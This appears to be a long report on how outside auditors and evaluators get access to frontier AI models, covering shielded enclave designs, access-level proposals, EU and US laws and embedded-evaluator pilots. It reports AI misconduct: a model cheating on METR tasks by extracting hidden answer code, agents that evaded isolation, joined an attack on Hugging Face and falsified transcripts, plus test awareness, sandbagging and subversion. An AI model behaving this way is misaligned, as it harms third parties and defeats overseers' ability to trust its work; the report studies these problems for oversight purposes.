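The exit is harder to design because it must let useful results out while blocking leaks. A probe score or an accuracy figure is easy to approve, but a researcher who finds something unexpected may want to examine thousands of raw activations, and a strict exit would prevent that kind of exploration. The proposal is presented only as a way to bound the risk of extraction, and it includes an analysis of the risks that remain.

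It also describes three ways to deploy the system, each of which distributes trust differently. The hardware is weaker against someone who can physically tamper with it, so the auditor's test is more exposed if the developer hosts the machines, and the weights are more exposed if an outside party does.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* calls the shielded hardware ready for production, but the instrumentation layer still has to be built and tested. The hardware may also not be ready for the largest models. *AViD Workshop 2026* says current systems are typically unsuitable for models with several terabytes of weights, and Trask and colleagues list large clusters of shielded machines as a future step.

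### RUSI's map of the risks

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set out to match each kind of access with the security measures it needs. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including staff at frontier developers, and held three workshops in late 2025. Google supported the work.

Their matrix rates the risks of outside access, including theft of the model, reconstruction of the methods behind it, tampering, accidental exposure and stolen passwords. Permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall. For theft, they rate ordinary queries as medium risk and permission to read the internals as high risk.

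That high rating applies to a category that combines reading activations with reading weights. Someone who can read the weights can copy the model, but nobody has shown that reading activations makes this possible. The rating is therefore weak evidence about the risk of the glass-box design, which is meant to give access to activations without giving access to weights. Hurel and colleagues also describe their ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical.

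One of their examples shows why developers hesitate. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. To guard against theft, they recommend measures including enclaves and environments that block exports, logs of each session, and security screening of staff. They also recommend credentials that expire automatically, so that access doesn't outlast its purpose.

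Under the framework, developers and evaluators would make such measures routine by agreeing on common terms, adopting shared practices for granting and revoking access, and revising the ratings as they gain experience. Revising the ratings matters most for activations, since real incidents could show whether their high rating is justified.

### What the pilots tested

In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried a shielded evaluation using software from the non-profit OpenMined. They ran GPT-2, whose weights were already public, on five rows of a biology dataset. The trial helped identify missing security features, but OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial involved no real secrets.

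Google DeepMind went further in August 2026, when *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small closed model, on secret prompts from two outside groups. The prompts from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, and those from Singapore's AI safety institute covered harmful content in the local context.

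Each side requested an attestation, uploaded its material and reviewed the other's code. The enclave ran the test only after both sides had approved it. The party that started the enclave had no special power except to switch it off. The evaluators never saw the weights, and Google never saw the prompts or replies.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could check, because rewriting Gemini's software with only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering. They also note that outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators had to place more trust in the company whose model they were testing.

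The pilot protected questions and answers, and did not give the evaluators activations. Just the published set-up gives a clue to the size of the model's weights, since it had one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory and the weights presumably fit into that. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that developers can consider even this size highly sensitive.

Pour Demain's trial recorded activations from GLM-5.1, a Z.AI model with about 744 billion parameters, inside an enclave on eight H200 GPUs. The team used vLLM-Lens, an existing interpretability tool, which suggests that such tools can work in shielded hardware with little change. McCann-Sayles and Verma, who report the results, work for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave. Neither trial gave an outside auditor the activations of a closed model, so the central promise of the glass-box design is still untested.

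### How much speed shielding costs

Measured slowdowns from running programs inside an enclave range from about 1% to 40%. The GPU calculates at nearly full speed there, but encryption slows its communication with the rest of the computer. Most of the variation comes from how often a program needs that communication.

| Test | Slowdown from shielding |
|---|---|
| B200 GPUs, well-configured software | 1% to 3% |
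| B200 GPUs, standard software | 30% to 40% |
| One H100, two small models | 21% to 30% longer per request |
| GLM-5.1 on H200s, ordinary use | 7% |
| GLM-5.1 on H200s, recording activations | 33% |

The B200 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) by Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai. The H100 figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Google reports an overhead below 5% in its pilot, but takes that number from a 2023 Nvidia article.

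Recording activations is slower because the hooks that record them do not run while vLLM replays recorded GPU instructions. vLLM-Lens therefore turns the replay off, so the computer has to send the instructions to the GPU one by one across the encrypted link.

McCann-Sayles and Verma also give timings that separate these effects, apparently from another model. Ordinary vLLM took 0.445 seconds without shielding. Switching off the replay raised this to 1.589 seconds, and running the hooks inside an enclave raised it to 2.168. Together, the two changes increased the time almost fivefold, and the enclave added less than switching off the replay did. They suggest switching off the replay only for the layers that have hooks.

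Processing many texts together should also help, since Asad and Grunseid found that part of the overhead is fixed and matters less in large batches. The added cost is modest in any case, since a 33% slowdown on servers that cost $87 an hour adds about $29 to a one-hour job.

### Is it the model that customers use?

A developer could give auditors a better-behaved model than the one it sells. Goyal and colleagues found that access to the internals made it easier to detect a developer who swaps the inputs, but their probe had to guess from patterns in the activations. An attestation can offer firmer evidence if it includes a hash of the weights:

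hash(weights in the audit) = hash(weights in the public service)

A hash identifies a file without revealing its contents. *AViD Workshop 2026* confirms that current hardware can prove a chip has loaded the expected model.

The difficulty is showing that the model the public uses is the one that was audited. An attestation from a test server doesn't cover the servers that answer the public, so those have to run in enclaves too. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes such a system, with a prototype on Amazon's cloud. The enclave runs the audit, signs the result and publishes it in a public registry, where users can check that the model they are using is the one that passed.

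A developer might still run the attested server only for people who check and send everyone else to a different one. To prevent this, the enclave can create a new encryption key when it starts and include the public half in its attestation. A user who encrypts a message with that key knows that only the attested machine can read it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds a signature to each output before it leaves the enclave, which gives the user a lasting record.

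The same weights can behave differently under different system prompts and filters, so the attestation would have to cover those too. Because any change produces a new hash, a developer that updates its service every week would also need a rule for deciding which changes require a new audit. For example, rounding the weights to fewer bits changes the hash completely but may hardly affect the answers.

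MIRI, an American research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, describes an approach for parties who can't agree on which chips to trust in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. Devices on the network cables record what goes in and out, and separate hardware can rerun some of the computations to check that the results match. Guards and inspections have to ensure that nobody has wired in a hidden machine. This would be elaborate for a routine audit, but it might suit agreements between rival governments.

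Auditors without any of this can send the same prompts to the audited copy and the public service and compare the answers. A clear difference could mean that the models were swapped, or perhaps only that the system prompts differ. Matching answers are weaker evidence, because the two models could still differ on prompts that nobody tried.

### Developers' objections

Developers worry that outsiders will learn trade secrets, steal the weights or tamper with the model. Hurel and colleagues report that these fears have led to conservative access policies. Keeping the weights in an enclave and limiting what can leave it addresses most of the concern about theft. It protects trade secrets less well, because useful measurements can reveal facts about a model's design. Contracts and clean teams are better suited to protecting trade secrets, because the developer can't withhold facts that an auditor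 needs.

Tampering is the easiest of the three to prevent. An auditor can steer or fine-tune a separate copy of the model without changing the one customers use, and the developer deletes the copy afterwards.

Engineering time is a harder problem. Trask and colleagues found that the human work of legal agreements and code review had replaced computing costs as the main bottleneck. Adding access to activations would increase that work, because a closed model runs on private software that no public interpretability tool supports.

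However, an auditor's interface could share much of the equipment that developers already use or are developing. Anthropic monitors its models' activations on a large scale, so it already has tools for reading them. According to *OTRO*, Meta, Microsoft and Google are building shielded services to protect their customers' data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for a system that could protect user data, model weights or both.

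Software might also reduce the time people spend on reviews. In a demonstration from *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, an open-source language model runs inside an enclave and follows instructions that both sides have agreed on. The model could read confidential material and release only the answer, but both sides would have to trust its judgement, including its ability to resist misleading text in that material.

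Refusing access also has drawbacks. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested, and that without it governments may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that secure infrastructure can allow deeper scrutiny with limited loss of security, but that developers and auditors have implemented little of what is possible.

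A developer could begin by letting outsiders run a few approved probes on one layer of one model, with a filter that releases only the scores. This would expose far less than a general research service but still let an outsider repeat a search for unspoken test awareness. It would also show how much staff time an audit takes and which requests the filter has to block, evidence that the present designs lack.

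## What access do proposals, standards and laws call for?

Under structured access, a developer lets outsiders use a model only in specified ways. The developer keeps the weights and stops people from getting around these limits by altering or copying the model. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) presented this as an alternative to releasing AI systems openly.

GPT-3 was an early example. OpenAI offered it through an interface, banned certain uses, such as targeted political advertising, and could cut off anyone who broke the rules. Researchers used the same interface to study how truthful and biased the model was.

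Shevlane, in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, also asked how much of a model's internals a developer could expose before an attacker could steal the model. One suggestion was to let researchers send in code and get back only the results, as they do with some health records. Shevlane also wanted developers to share earlier checkpoints and give researchers special logins with deeper access than customers have. Governments could require that outsiders be able to study widely used models. The laws and bills since then mostly give access to regulators and auditors instead.

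### What researchers needed in 2023

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, investigated what an interface for researchers should offer. They collected safety papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller organisations had published since 2020, added papers that cited them, and kept 66 after screening. For each paper, they recorded how the researchers had accessed the model and what they had done with it. They also interviewed 12 AI researchers.

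The most important kinds of access varied by field. In the table, alignment means making models behave as their users want, and robustness means making them withstand attacks and unfamiliar inputs.

| Field | Papers | Most important access |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 25 | Reading and changing activations and weights |
| Alignment | 19 | Fine-tuning, sets of related models, details of training |
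| Evaluation | 15 | Sampling many replies, sometimes after fine-tuning |
| Robustness | 7 | Fine-tuning, logits, gradients |

None of the 25 interpretability papers relied on a commercial interface alone. In 14, the researchers studied models that they or their employer had built, and in nine they used open models. The other two combined several kinds of access. Only one in 18 university papers used a model built in-house, compared with 26 of the 37 company papers.

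These numbers probably overstate how many researchers had inside access, because the search began with papers from AI companies. Published papers also can't show which projects researchers had to give up. But in the interviews, seven of the 12 researchers, all based at universities, said that access largely determined which projects they pursued.

One interviewee described studying how a model keeps track of what x and y stand for after a user defines them. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open models of the time struggled, so there was little point in looking inside them for the mechanism.

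Missing information also caused problems. One author explained a model's odd behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on human feedback. After publication, several credible sources told the author that the developer had not.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API", an interface with more functions than the one customers use. It would provide logits, fine-tuning, information about training, sets of related models, and continued access to old versions. The most trusted researchers would get the most sensitive access, and a board independent of the developer's research could decide on each request.

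They left out reading and changing a model's internals, even though interpretability depends on both. Their reasons were that the internals were too sensitive and the methods too immature.

Interpretability methods have matured a good deal since 2023, when one interviewee thought that none was ready for the largest models. Goodfire has now trained a sparse autoencoder on a model with a trillion parameters, and Anthropic uses white-box methods in its own audits before release.

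The worry about sensitivity is based partly on a claim that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximately infer the weights "without significant difficulty", but Bucknall and Trager cite no demonstration of this.

They also noticed that some interpretability work doesn't require seeing the internals. A researcher can train a probe without viewing the activations it learns from, or switch off part of a model without knowing its original values. One interviewee thought researchers could trace causes inside a model without learning the actual values. Another objected that this would still reveal a lot about the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its components.

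### Charnock and colleagues' three access levels

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, for a narrower group, evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities such as helping with cyberattacks. They consider access to the model, information about it and time to test it separately, then combine them in each level. Each level includes what the previous one allows.

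| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Replies, raw chain of thought, checkpoints, a version trained without refusals, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, token probabilities, control of sampling, filter scores | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards a custom objective; direct access to filters |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, design of safeguards | Detailed test methods, settings for tools and sampling | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
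| Time | At least 20 business days | No change | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the tests |

They also suggest AL3 for cases where secure technology can protect the model during white-box tests.

The token probabilities in AL2 can save an evaluator a great deal of sampling. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer with probability p. An evaluator who can only collect replies has to estimate p from n of them, with a standard error of:

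standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If p is one in a thousand, getting the standard error down to a tenth of p takes about 100,000 replies. With token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the probability of a particular answer from a single run:

log p(answer) = Σ_t log p(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

This covers only one wording of the answer, but a model could express the same dangerous content in many ways. It also requires an interface that scores text the evaluator supplies.

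Token probabilities can partly make up for a short test period, but Charnock and colleagues doubt that one kind of access can fully replace another. An evaluator with every document about the training data could still miss a backdoor that white-box methods would find. Extra documents are also of little use to an evaluator who has no time to read them. During a long test period, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that differs from the one tested.

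Charnock and colleagues include some activations in their general description of grey-box access but not in AL2, so an evaluator would get none until AL3. They call AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers today. They describe AL3 as more experimental because they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

Charnock and colleagues base their access levels on the EU's Code of Practice, which has separate standards for best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They decide what counts as the state of the art largely by what access developers have already granted. This is circular, because by that measure access to activations will stay beyond the state of the art until a developer voluntarily grants it. Charnock and colleagues accept that the Code can be read in other ways and expect their levels to change as practice does.

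### Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels

In a proposal from the same month, Brundage and colleagues start from how confident the auditor needs to be and work out the access from there. They want auditors to examine the entire company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. Their scheme has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Access to models | Length | Rough cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
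|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box, with chain of thought and logits | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box, with all safeguards removable | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | White-box, plus tamper-evident records of the whole infrastructure | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

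Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain, and the last two dates assume large investments soon.

An AAL-1 auditor mostly takes the company's word and looks for obvious problems. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests, which can expose carelessness or selective reporting. An AAL-3 audit should catch most attempts to hide something. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that a company with ample resources is trying to cheat, such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

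The AAL proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Neither requires full white-box access. AAL-2 auditors are supposed to use "access to model internals" to look for sandbagging, but the proposal doesn't specify whether this includes activations or only logits and similar data. Comprehensive interpretability research begins at AAL-3.

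If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count that against it, as financial auditors do. They also worry about auditors who depend on income from the companies they audit. At AAL-3, the auditor's funding would have to come from someone else.

### AEF-1 and the disagreement about activations

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published the AEF-1 standard in 2025. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, the standard sets minimum conditions for an evaluation, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Evaluators should also learn about the system prompt, the training, earlier internal tests and known weaknesses where these are relevant. If customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well.

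Brundage and colleagues add that AEF-1 doesn't allow an evaluator's payment to depend on the results. Evaluators must also disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

Under AEF-1, whether an evaluator needs activations depends on what they are testing. They are probably unnecessary for measuring how well a model writes attack code, but necessary for detecting unspoken awareness of being tested. Charnock and colleagues reserve access to activations for exceptional models or well-protected tests, while Brundage and colleagues guarantee it only in audits designed to catch concealment.

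The experiments on auditing fit AEF-1's approach best, because the most useful access depended on the fault. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, fine-tuning helped more than reading activations, which supports Charnock and colleagues' decision to allow fine-tuning at a lower access level. But neither scheme has a level for an evaluator who only wants to run a lie-detection probe on one layer. That evaluator would need AL3, which also includes gradients, filters and much of the developer's confidential information.

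The weakness of AEF-1 is that someone has to decide what access is "sufficient". The developer controls the model, so an evaluator who disagrees with the developer may have to accept less access or decline the work.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether it complies with the law, if the developer's documents aren't enough to tell, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

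The article doesn't mention activations, gradients or weights, but "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to include them. A developer could still dispute whether a particular request was appropriate.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. They act on its behalf, so they don't need a contract with the developer. The public presumably pays them, but the developer has to bear the cost of providing access. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since August 2026 with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

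Developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The Code covers a developer's own evaluations and the outside evaluators the developer brings in. Signatories must give these evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, including at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring signatories to provide at least AL1. They infer this partly from its rule on monitoring models after release, which entitles outside evaluators to a model's chain of thought and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers may also provide activations to reduce the risk of missing a model that hides its abilities, but they don't have to. The Code also requires them to give evaluators adequate resources, so developers bear at least part of the cost.

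On this reading, a developer could therefore satisfy the Code without showing anyone its model's activations, but the Commission could still request them. Neither document gives university researchers a general right to study a model's internals, though the Commission could appoint some of them as experts.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed American proposal. Members of both parties introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require two kinds of outside review.

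A bill co-sponsored by Rep. Lori Trahan would require large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) and undergo an annual compliance audit to check whether they had followed it. These developers are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

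Very large developers, with at least ten times the spending and more than a hundred times the revenue, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. The organisation would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough, including those for models it uses only internally, and would report at least every six months.

Both kinds of reviewer would get timely access to materials, records, personnel, systems and any other information "reasonably necessary" for their work. The access provisions don't mention activations or gradients. The bill defines model weights, but mainly to require companies to protect them and report their theft.

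The access that is "reasonably necessary" would depend on the task. A compliance auditor could do much of the job with documents and interviews. But if the company's framework relied on probes to detect dangerous behaviour, the auditor would have a good argument for testing those probes on the model.

A verification organisation would have a stronger claim to access. To get a licence, it would have to submit a plan describing the methods and technologies it intended to use. If the department approved a plan that included interpretability, the company would find it hard to argue that activations were unnecessary. The department would also have to revoke the licence of any organisation whose methods had become obsolete. If models learned to recognise most tests, this rule could push reviewers towards looking inside them.

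Companies could still impose security measures, such as requiring a compliance auditor to work on their premises without copying documents or taking notes. For verification organisations, these restrictions would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect confidential business information. The organisations would have to report any material limit on their access, so a government official reading the report would learn if a company had refused to provide activations. The company could redact some details from the public version. Failure to provide the required access could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day.

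The Commerce Department could order extra assessments to check earlier findings, and it could see the verification organisation's full report and supporting materials. Academic researchers would have no similar rights under the access provisions and would mostly have to rely on redacted reports.

Under the bill, the developer would hire both the compliance auditor and the verification organisation and, in practice, would probably pay them. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on its findings. To get a licence, a verification organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, which could be difficult if its main income came from a few AI companies. The bill would leave the detailed rules on funding and conflicts of interest to the department, and would require Congress's audit office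 to study the market every year.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Under both laws, outsiders get documents but not access to a model, and developers pay to produce those documents.

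Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, lead sponsor of the federal FRONTIER Act, describes the act as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. If Congress passed the act, its federal audit could replace the Illinois audit before any developer had undergone the state one.

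### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Duball describes it as a four-point plan that keeps the United States on a course of self-regulation (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

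*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised to set up strong internal controls and work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls worked. A committee of each company's board would evaluate the auditors' reports.

The auditor checks the company's controls, so a developer could keep this promise without letting anyone examine a model's activations. The pledge resembles the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit, but without fines or a legal right of access. The companies would presumably choose and pay the auditors.

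Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The accord leaves open turning its steps into law later. If Congress wrote the accord's promise of an external auditor into law, it would still have to decide what that auditor was entitled to see.

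## What access have outside evaluators actually been given?

Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a frontier model through an interface shortly before its release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models to test. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside the companies. These evaluators can consult far more documents and staff, but only one group, Goodfire, has an announced role studying a model's internals.

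### Testing before release

On 26 June 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR API access to the finished model, along with a "railfree" version without safeguards and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also provided a guide to running the model as a coding agent and answered a questionnaire about risk. METR's list of what it received doesn't include logits, activations or earlier checkpoints.

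METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. But METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

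| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. An evaluator who saw only the final scores would have arrived at the last figure without knowing anything was wrong.

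The tests focused on Sol's abilities rather than its intentions. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's bad behaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that a later model might behave better only because it had learned to avoid detection. It wrote that evaluators can't rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

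METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the summary. According to METR, the team checked only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR asked readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

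### The Hugging Face investigation

Less than two weeks later, OpenAI started an experiment in which tens of thousands of AI agents tried to exploit flaws in test software. The agents ran on several models, including Sol and an unreleased internal model. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face.

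OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. After their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, the company invited them back for two more days. After their second report pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them again in mid-August and gave them a more complete set of transcripts. They spent six days on site in all.

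The researchers worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, each recording what one agent did and wrote. Neither source contains activations. The researchers also could not query the main model involved, so they could not put it back in a similar situation, or record its activations there, to see why it behaved as it did.

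The team's account of the agents' motives therefore depends on what the agents wrote. Their writing is usually informative, and many agents openly acknowledged that the attack went beyond their task. But the agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. A probe for reward hacking, like Goodfire's, might have offered a separate check.

On 28 July, the day before the first visit, METR published its views on what a thorough investigation of this kind requires. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, reconstruct the incident from complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, METR would also like the developer to retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. OpenAI's staff answered the three researchers'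 questions and supplied many transcripts, but the investigation fell well short of what METR had described.

The researchers' investigation covered seven questions, including how the agents had collaborated and why they had joined the attack. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. Earlier incidents during training were out of scope, as were OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers could report what the agents had done, but not whether training had rewarded similar behaviour before.

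OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

Three people worked on site for six days. To read all the transcripts in that time, each would have had to read about 72 a day and do nothing else, and METR describes every transcript as extremely long. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable".

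### The September pledges

The attack drew public attention to what AI companies do with models before release. In September, leaders of frontier AI companies called for pacing frontier AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step (Apollo Research, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed with a similar pledge on 12 September (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

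Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" is ambiguous because access varies among an AI company's employees. Some can run any experiment on a model's activations, while others never see them. The pledge could therefore mean full white-box access or little more than office space, a laptop and permission to ask questions.

OpenAI published principles for outside assessors ten days later. The principles cover four areas of work and give the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

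### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had already been working at Anthropic for a month when Altman made his pledge. It wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff were there from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time.

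METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. This mattered less than it would have in a search for hidden behaviour, because METR was studying the company, and activations would not have answered its question.

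METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's combined index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as earlier progress, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

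Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

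The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. Another expert might have interpreted the same data differently, but the public report doesn't include enough information for them to try.

The arrangement left METR free to disagree with Anthropic, which also shared a private version of its August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

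### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. OpenAI presented the pilots as a way to keep its commitments under the White House Accord. Depending on the assessment, the groups may get access to model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff.

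**Apollo Research.** Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for subversion, which means that a model covertly works against its developer's efforts to align or control it. Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
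4. If a model reasoned about subversion, someone would be able to detect it.

Apollo had proposed nearly the same claims six weeks earlier in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), so the evaluator largely chose its own questions. OpenAI controls the evidence, and for the first stage it promised access to selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and records of changes to training.

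Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect what readers can judge.

**METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can sample from checkpoints made during the run and study records of what the model did. Within the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and can follow up on what it finds. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on a separate test of the company's monitoring systems.

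By having each checkpoint generate text, METR can find out when a behaviour appeared. But without activations, it would be limited to black-box methods.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce's staff will use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and can read raw chains of thought. They can also examine selected tests and a large number of old transcripts, and use some of their own tools on the models. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027 but hasn't settled the details with OpenAI.

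OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will use the AEF-1 standard to document its working conditions. It can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full findings.

Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is awkward because unreleased models are one of the main reasons to put evaluators inside a company. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its testers, the board committee would learn of it, but Transluce could not tell the public.

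The table compares these arrangements with METR's work at Anthropic. OpenAI also has general rules on publication for embedded assessors.

| Arrangement | Duration | Models and checkpoints | Reading model internals | Who chooses the questions | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks | Data on released and unreleased models; no unrestricted use of unreleased ones | Evidence described is records and interviews | Single topic: how far AI speeds up research | Anthropic may remove non-public information; METR may disclose this |
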